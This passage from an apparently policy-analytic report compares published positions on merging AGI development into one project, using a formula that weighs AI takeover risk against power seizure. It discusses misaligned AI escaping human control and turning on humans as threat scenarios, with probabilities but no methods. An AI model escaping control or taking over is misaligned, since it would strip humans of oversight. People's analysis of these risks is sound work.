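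Hadshar and Davidson also point out that the good versions of the two arrangements are probably correlated, since both depend on a competent US government. Suppose a competent government would produce the good version of whichever arrangement it chose, and an incompetent one would produce the bad version. With the numbers in the table, a single project is then the better bet only if the chance of competence is above 96 percent.

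### If a merger were inevitable

Hadshar and Davidson don't think AGI development will inevitably end up in a single project, and they answer three arguments that it will. They accept that if it were inevitable, it would be better to start working on a good version of that project now.

The first is that training may become so expensive that only one developer can afford it. They reply that two developers can survive if total revenues are more than double the cost of training, because each could cover its costs with half the revenue. Antitrust law also works against monopolies, and competition may produce enough innovation to make up for the duplicated work. The revenue calculation is a little optimistic, since two competitors would probably charge less than a monopolist and so have less revenue to divide.

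The second argument is that the first company to automate AI research will leave the others behind. Hadshar and Davidson take this very seriously, but think governments could prevent it. They could supervise how the leader trains and uses its AI, or make it sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. They could also make it sell competitors the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. (Effective computing power counts better algorithms as well as more chips.) If effective computing power were growing tenfold every two years, this would keep competitors within about two years of the leader. If automated research made it grow tenfold in a month, competitors would be about a month behind, but a month's lead might then be enough to win.

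The third argument is that governments will take control for national security reasons. Hadshar and Davidson reply that a government can be heavily involved without merging AI projects, as it is with defence contractors. The American armed forces' requirement to use several AI vendors is a current example.

If centralization really were inevitable, several projects would drop out of the comparison, and the choice would be between designs. Design A would be better than design B when

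(f_A − f_B) × a > (k_A − k_B) × h × r + (m_A − m_B)

Suppose a is 20 percent, h is 10 percent and r is 0.6. For a national project, f is 0.1, k is 2 and there are no other losses. A coalition is slower and more awkward, so f is 0.08 and m is 0.5 points, but k is only 1.4. Compared with keeping several companies, the national project adds 4 points of expected loss and the coalition adds 1.3. Someone who thinks a merger can still be avoided should therefore oppose both, but should support the coalition if sure that a merger is coming.

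## Do published estimates fall on opposite sides of the threshold?

The published estimates don't show supporters and opponents of a single project on opposite sides of the break-even ratio. Of the six people or teams compared here, three favour some form of single project and three oppose one. We can place two of the opponents, at least roughly, relative to that ratio, but none of the supporters, though some supporters may have given figures elsewhere. Those two opponents' estimates of the probability of AI takeover differ by a factor of about five.

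### Six positions

The six are Hadshar and Davidson, MacAskill, Aschenbrenner, Kokotajlo, the three MAGIC authors, and Katzke and Futerman. For Kokotajlo, the nearest thing to an estimate of the chance of a seizure of power comes from his colleagues. *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (Kastner, 2025) describes how the head of a company might seize power. Members of the AI Futures Project team put the chance of a chief executive using AI to become dictator at between 2 and 20 percent, assuming no AI takeover happens.

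| Who | Position on a single project | AI takeover | Seizure of power | Date | Exact event and horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadshar and Davidson | Tentatively against merging western projects | Below 10% | About 10% (Davidson alone) | 2024, revised 2025; Davidson's figure 2025 | Doom from misalignment, no horizon; a coup in the United States within 30 years |
| MacAskill | Tentatively for a US-led coalition of democracies, with growing doubts | | | 2026 | |
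| Aschenbrenner | For a US government project, backed by allies | | | 2024 | |
| Kokotajlo | Against any AI monopoly | More likely than not | 2–20% (his team's range) | 2026; team's range 2025 | AIs turning on humans under current conditions, no horizon; a chief executive becoming dictator if AI doesn't take over |
| Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis | For one developer for the whole world (MAGIC) | | | 2023 | |
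| Katzke and Futerman | Against a US race to superintelligence | No position taken | | 2024 | |

A blank cell doesn't prove that the person never gave a number. Aschenbrenner and the MAGIC authors in particular may have given one in interviews or other writing.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman explicitly take no position on the real likelihood of losing control of a superintelligence. The paper does include two percentages, but only to illustrate how a state that cares above all about its own survival might reason. If such a state were the United States, and it saw a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China would build one if America didn't, it would go ahead because the first risk is smaller.

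They also oppose a national race to superintelligence rather than a merger itself. Someone could accept their whole argument and still want to merge the American companies, provided the merged project didn't race.

Some apparent supporters are hard to place for a similar reason. Katzke and Futerman write that the 2024 report of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for acquiring AGI. The recommendation as they quote it includes no requirement that private companies stop. They also list Dario Amodei among the advocates of an American-led effort, because he called for a coalition of democracies to achieve "robust military superiority" through AI. A coalition could do that by buying AI from several companies, without a single project.

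### Hadshar and Davidson's verdict

In their Forethought note, Hadshar and Davidson firmly conclude that it's very unclear whether centralizing would be good or bad, and that no one should be very confident that it would be good. They tentatively conclude that centralizing is probably net bad because of the risks from concentrated power, and they publish this view mainly so that other people can disagree with it.

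They think concentrated power is a major way to lose much of the future's value. It could lead to a permanent dictatorship, and even without a coup, fewer people would have a say in what kind of future to build. They also doubt that a project's checks and balances would prevent this.

They then argue that the benefits probably wouldn't make up for this. A merger "wouldn't significantly reduce AI takeover risk", because they expect China to react and think regulation could curb the race between western companies. The reaction they expect from China also makes them doubt that a merger would make the United States much more likely to reach AGI first. They think separate companies could be secure enough with the government's help, though they admit they aren't security experts.

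Their own estimate of doom from misalignment is below 10 percent, and they haven't modelled the trade-off between AI takeover and concentrated power.

Hadshar and Davidson's own list of ways they could be wrong suggests that the argument doesn't depend entirely on that low estimate, although one reader thought it did. The right-hand column of this table restates each item in terms of the break-even formula.

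| How the verdict could be wrong | What would change |
|---|---|
| Only a central project can have good enough security | m, and f if the thief is China |
| Governments fail to regulate racing between western companies | The baseline, and so a and s |
| China speeds up less than the United States does | f |
| Somebody finds a robust way to share access and prevent coups | k |
| AI takeover or dangerous technology outweighs concentrated power | a, h, r and m |
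| A really good single project becomes possible, or the realistic alternatives are bad | The form of project, or the baseline |
| Centralization is more inevitable than it seems | Several projects drop out of the comparison |

Only one of the seven is directly about how large the dangers are, and it mixes probability with badness.

To check the reader's objection with numbers, we can use the rough 10 percent that Davidson gave AXRP for each disaster, treat the two disasters as equally bad, and read "wouldn't significantly reduce" as a 2 percent relative cut in the risk of AI takeover (f = 0.02). A merger then breaks even if it multiplies the risk of a seizure of power by 1.02. If the risk of AI takeover were 50 percent, the break-even multiplier would rise only to 1.1, and Hadshar and Davidson should still oppose the merger.

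With an f of 0.1, however, the same change moves the limit from 1.1 to 1.5, the bottom of the plausible range for k. The reader's point therefore holds only for people who think a merger would prevent a fair share of takeovers. Hadshar and Davidson's conclusion depends more on their low f than on their low a.

### MacAskill's tentative support, and his doubts

In his note for Forethought, MacAskill compares an international project with three alternatives: a purely American government project, private companies under regulation, and a project led by the UN. He calls the international project the most desirable of the feasible options, but says he isn't confident about this. He is more confident that somebody should work out the best version now, in case a sudden political change makes such a project likely, and even people who hope the design is never needed could agree with that.

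He has three main hesitations: the arrangement would be very unusual, it might lead to worse and slower decisions, and it could concentrate power more than well-regulated private companies would. Well-regulated companies are a more demanding baseline than the voluntary promises of 2026.

He thinks most of the gain would come from the project having a monopoly on AGI, in practice or in law, and making it harder for the leading country to slide into dictatorship. In this report's terms, he wants the f of a monopoly without its usual k.

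MacAskill has become more hesitant since writing the first version, and he gives two reasons. He now thinks it more likely that any *software-only intelligence explosion*, in which AI rapidly improves AI through better algorithms without needing more chips, would be relatively muted. He also thinks it more likely that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment.

If the commercial argument is right, takeover is less likely with several companies, so a is lower. The value of s is probably lower too. If customers pay for AI that does what they want, competition pushes companies to do some of the same work that a merger would protect.

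A muted explosion reduces the value of a pause. MacAskill wants a monopoly largely because it would let the project pause during an intelligence explosion, when he thinks even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable. If AI improves over several years instead, separate companies and their regulators would get more time without a merger. The effect on k is less clear. One company would be less likely to pull far ahead of the others, so keeping them separate would offer better protection against a seizure of power. But a single project would also gain less of an advantage over the rest of the world.

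He gives no probability of AI takeover in the note, so we have to invent numbers to see how such a change could matter. Suppose h is 10 percent, r is 0.6, and the coalition's k is 1.4.

| | a | f | Highest k that breaks even | Coalition worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20% | 0.2 | 1.67 | Yes |
| Only f falls | 20% | 0.15 | 1.5 | Yes |
| Only a falls | 10% | 0.2 | 1.33 | No |
| Both fall | 10% | 0.15 | 1.25 | No |

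Here the lower probability of AI takeover reverses the answer. Of the six, MacAskill is the best evidence that headline probabilities matter, because he changed his mind partly in response to one. But he moved from tentative support to more hesitant support, and he was presumably near the threshold to begin with. The same change of view about alignment might not change the conclusion of someone far from the threshold.

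### High takeover risk, and against a monopoly

People who think AI is likely to be misaligned don't always support a single project. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that AI turning on humans is more likely than not under current conditions, and his median date for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028. But he thinks it would be "terrible for there to be a monopoly or oligopoly on AI".

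His reason is that whoever controls the AI will eventually control nearly everything. If AI runs the economy and the armed forces, a single giant army of AIs might answer to a tiny group of people, or to one man. He contrasts this with nuclear weapons, which are not much use to a president in a domestic political struggle. He wants several companies in several countries to have roughly equal AI, but he doesn't think that is enough, because a dozen chief executives and three presidents might collude. So Plan A would also make public how the companies train their models.

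If a is 50 percent, the lowest he could mean by "more likely than not", and the conditional risk of a dictator is his team's 2 to 20 percent, then the unconditional h is 1 to 10 percent, and AI takeover is 5 to 50 times as likely as a seizure of power. If presidents are as dangerous as chief executives, h roughly doubles and the ratio falls to between 2.5 and 25. With f at 0.1, k at 1.5 and r at 1, the break-even ratio is 5. Most of his range is above that, so on these numbers he has at least some reason to favor a merger.

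This is probably because he is comparing a monopoly with something better than today's companies. If a is 50 percent and f is 0.1, a merger would leave the risk of AI takeover at 45 percent. He puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at about 15 percent, and a single project would need an f of 0.7 to match that, before counting any added risk of dictatorship. No plausible value of k could make up the difference.

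However, Plan A puts the chance that governments will adopt it, or something like it, at only 5 to 20 percent. If the risk is 50 percent otherwise, the average risk is 43 to 48 percent, about the same as with a merger that was certain to happen. A merger isn't guaranteed either. Of the other options he discusses, Kokotajlo has some sympathy only for shutting down AI development, which he considers much more reasonable than racing with modest guardrails.

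So he may never have published a view on the exact comparison in the break-even formula. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* lists five broad plans, from doing nothing to a complete shutdown. One reader complained that it leaves out a US government takeover of the companies, although the political motives for one are strong and the Defense Production Act may provide the legal authority.

In one ending of the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, misaligned AI escapes human control. In the other, the government partly nationalizes AI in time to prevent this, and a small oversight committee ends up in charge. The AI Futures Project later called the committee's extreme concentration of power "less-than-desirable". So people who can imagine a government takeover helping with misalignment may still not recommend one.

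### Estimates from people with no clear position

The best-known estimates mostly come from people who haven't said whether they want one project or several. Common Dreams, a progressive American news site, has published two of them second-hand. In November 2026 it reported that Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist and Nobel laureate, puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10 to 20 percent. An opinion piece it ran in October quotes Amodei as putting the chance that "things go really, really badly" at 25 percent.

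Neither of them should be counted as a supporter of centralization. Senator Sanders cites Hinton's estimate as a reason to ban superintelligence. In September, he and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would ban it, pause advanced AI until there are federal safety rules, and create a new cabinet-level agency. The opinion piece that quotes Amodei calls for federal licences, independent testing and a delay to Anthropic's sale of shares. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, wants the companies to stop training new frontier models immediately while America negotiates with China. All of these responses are compatible with a high value of a, and none requires a merger.

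A strong fear of powerful people doesn't settle the question either. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein thinks that superintelligence isn't coming and that the real danger is "technofascists". Her view implies that a is near zero and h is large, so on the formula she should reject a merger that made a seizure of power even slightly more likely. Spencer Ackerman also distrusts the companies' owners, but he wants the state to confiscate the companies. Even if two people agreed exactly on h, one who fears chief executives and trusts elected governments could think that nationalization would make k less than 1, while one who mainly fears presidents would expect it to make k much higher.

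### Why the figures are not interchangeable

People often call any of these numbers *p(doom)*, short for the probability of doom. Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)*, a compilation of such estimates, warns that they differ in what they count as doom, the period they cover and the conditions they assume. These differences can easily change which side of the threshold a person seems to be on.

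Hinton's 10 to 20 percent is an estimate of the risk of extinction, but AI takeover also includes cases in which humans survive without power. If half of all takeovers killed everyone, and AI couldn't cause extinction in any other way, his estimate would imply a takeover risk of 20 to 40 percent. If a quarter did, it would imply 40 to 80 percent. Hinton could therefore think takeover is more likely than Amodei does, even though Amodei's headline figure is higher.

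Amodei's event is broad enough that it might include both AI takeover and a seizure of power. If 20 of his 25 percentage points were for takeover and 5 for a seizure of power, the ratio of a to h would be 4, but it would be 0.25 if the split were reversed. With f at 0.3, k at 1.5 and r at 1, a merger is worthwhile above a ratio of 1.67, so his estimate could support a merger or count against one. Some of the 25 percent might also be for wars or terrorism, which the formula includes in m.

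A risk of 1 percent a year adds up to 26 percent over 30 years, so two people with the same belief can publish very different numbers if they use different time horizons. A fixed horizon can also make a delay look like a reduction in risk. Suppose that AGI brings a 20 percent risk of takeover whenever somebody builds it, and that a merger lowers the chance of AGI within ten years from 90 to 60 percent. The ten-year risk falls from 18 to 12 percent, so f appears to be a third. But if somebody later builds AGI anyway, under the same conditions, the merger has delayed the risk without reducing it.

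A published estimate can also depend on what the forecaster expects governments to do. In the formula, a is the risk if several projects continue under a stated baseline. Kokotajlo's "more likely than not" fits this well because he specifies current conditions. But if someone expects a 30 percent risk if the race continues and a 10 percent risk under a treaty, and gives the treaty a one-in-four chance, their overall estimate is 25 percent, while the value of a for racing companies is 30 percent.

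Surveys of experts have all of these problems, and averaging the answers can also hide disagreement. If half the respondents put AI takeover at 20 percent and a seizure of power at 5 percent, and the other half give the opposite answers, both averages are 12.5 percent. The ratio of the averages is 1, but each respondent's own ratio is either 4 or 0.25, and the two groups may disagree completely about a merger. A survey of extinction risk alone would be even less informative. A useful survey would need each respondent's estimates for both disasters, with and without a single project.

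### How much extra danger could each estimate justify?

Despite these problems, we can put the headline figures into the formula to see how much they could matter. Rearranging it gives the concentration multiplier at which a merger breaks even:

k = 1 + f × a / (h × r)

If the real k is below this number, the merger is worth it. The table sets h at 10 percent and leaves out other costs.

| a | f = 0.02, r = 1 | f = 0.1, r = 1 | f = 0.1, r = 0.3 | f = 0.3, r = 1 | f = 0.3, r = 0.3 |
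|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.02 | 1.1 | 1.33 | 1.3 | 2 |
| 25% | 1.05 | 1.25 | 1.83 | 1.75 | 3.5 |
| 50% | 1.1 | 1.5 | 2.67 | 2.5 | 6 |
| 70% | 1.14 | 1.7 | 3.33 | 3.1 | (8) |

The 8 in brackets is impossible because it would mean an 80 percent chance of a seizure of power on top of a 49 percent chance of AI takeover.

Given these limits and the k of 1.5 to 3 that seemed reasonable for an American merger, even a 70 percent risk of AI takeover can't justify one if f is 0.02. If f and r are both 0.3, a 10 percent risk is enough unless k is above 2. Between these cases, the answer can depend on the headline probability. If k is 1.5, f is 0.3 and r is 1, a merger becomes worthwhile once a passes about 17 percent, which is inside Hinton's range if we treat extinction as takeover. At Amodei's 25 percent, a merger would be worthwhile in that case but not if f were 0.1.

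The next table repeats this for the conditional version of the formula. It sets h′, the risk in futures without an AI takeover, at 10 percent and shows the highest k′ a merger could have.

| a | f = 0.02, r = 1 | f = 0.1, r = 1 | f = 0.1, r = 0.3 | f = 0.3, r = 1 | f = 0.3, r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.02 | 1.1 | 1.36 | 1.29 | 2.04 |
| 25% | 1.06 | 1.29 | 2.04 | 1.82 | 3.94 |
| 50% | 1.18 | 1.82 | 3.94 | 3.08 | 8.46 |
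| 70% | 1.4 | 2.7 | 7.12 | 4.71 | No limit |

"No limit" means that the merger would be worth it even if a seizure of power were certain in every future without an AI takeover. In that column, a seizure of power removes only 30 percent of a good future's value, and the merger raises the chance of avoiding an AI takeover from 30 to 51 percent.

Headline probabilities matter more in this version of the calculation. Someone whose headline probability is 70 percent can accept a k′ of 2.7 when f is only 0.1, compared with a k of 1.7 in the simpler version.

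The size of h′ matters just as much. With a at 50 percent, f at 0.1 and r at 1, the AI Futures Project team's estimate of 2 percent would allow a k′ of about 5.5, while its estimate of 20 percent would allow only about 1.4. Two members of the team could agree about misalignment, China and the value of a pause, and still fall on opposite sides of the threshold because one thinks chief executives are more likely to seize power.

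### Where the disagreement lies

With the plausible ranges from earlier (f from 0.08 to 0.125, k from 1.5 to 3, and r from 0.3 to 1), the break-even ratio is between 1.2 and 25. Davidson's ratio of about 1 is just below this range, which fits his opposition to a single project. Kokotajlo's ratio of 5 to 50 overlaps most of the range and extends well above it, but he also opposes a single project, despite his very high estimate of the probability of AI takeover. On this evidence, headline probabilities don't distinguish supporters from opponents.

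Comparing Aschenbrenner with Katzke and Futerman is more informative, because they disagree even though they all argue from the premise that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage. They disagree about war, the value of a lead and the prospects for a treaty, which in the formula are disagreements about f and m. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is, so that probability can't be what divides them from Aschenbrenner.

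Hadshar, Davidson and MacAskill are an even closer comparison. All three have worked on the question at Forethought. MacAskill commented on drafts of the note about a western project, and Hadshar helped to edit MacAskill's proposal, so they probably know one another's arguments. They all worry about dictatorship and treat regulated companies as a serious alternative. The clearest difference is the form of project, since MacAskill's coalition could have a lower k and a higher f than the American project that Hadshar and Davidson mostly have in mind. Different views of misalignment could also contribute to the disagreement, but without a figure from MacAskill we can't tell how much.

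MAGIC and Kokotajlo's Plan A would both have governments hold back the most dangerous AI, but MAGIC would give the remaining work to one organisation and Plan A would share it among many. This dispute also seems to be mainly about k and which alternative is realistic, since MAGIC raises concerns about competing developers and Kokotajlo worries about whoever ends up without competitors.

It is harder to tell how much of the disagreement is about r. Davidson thinks that rule by a human usurper would probably be somewhat worse than AI takeover, which helps explain why he gives concentrated power so much weight. A supporter who put r at 0.3 and agreed with him about everything else could tolerate more than three times as large an increase in the risk of a seizure of power. That difference could be enough to put them on opposite sides of the threshold, but we would need a supporter's estimate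 of r to know.

None of the six gives numerical values for f, k and r for a particular merger. The two we can place have published something about a and h, but one gives only a lower bound for a and the other only an upper bound. If Aschenbrenner, MacAskill and the MAGIC paper all put AI takeover above 50 percent, headline probabilities would separate them from Hadshar and Davidson quite well, though Kokotajlo would still be on the wrong side.
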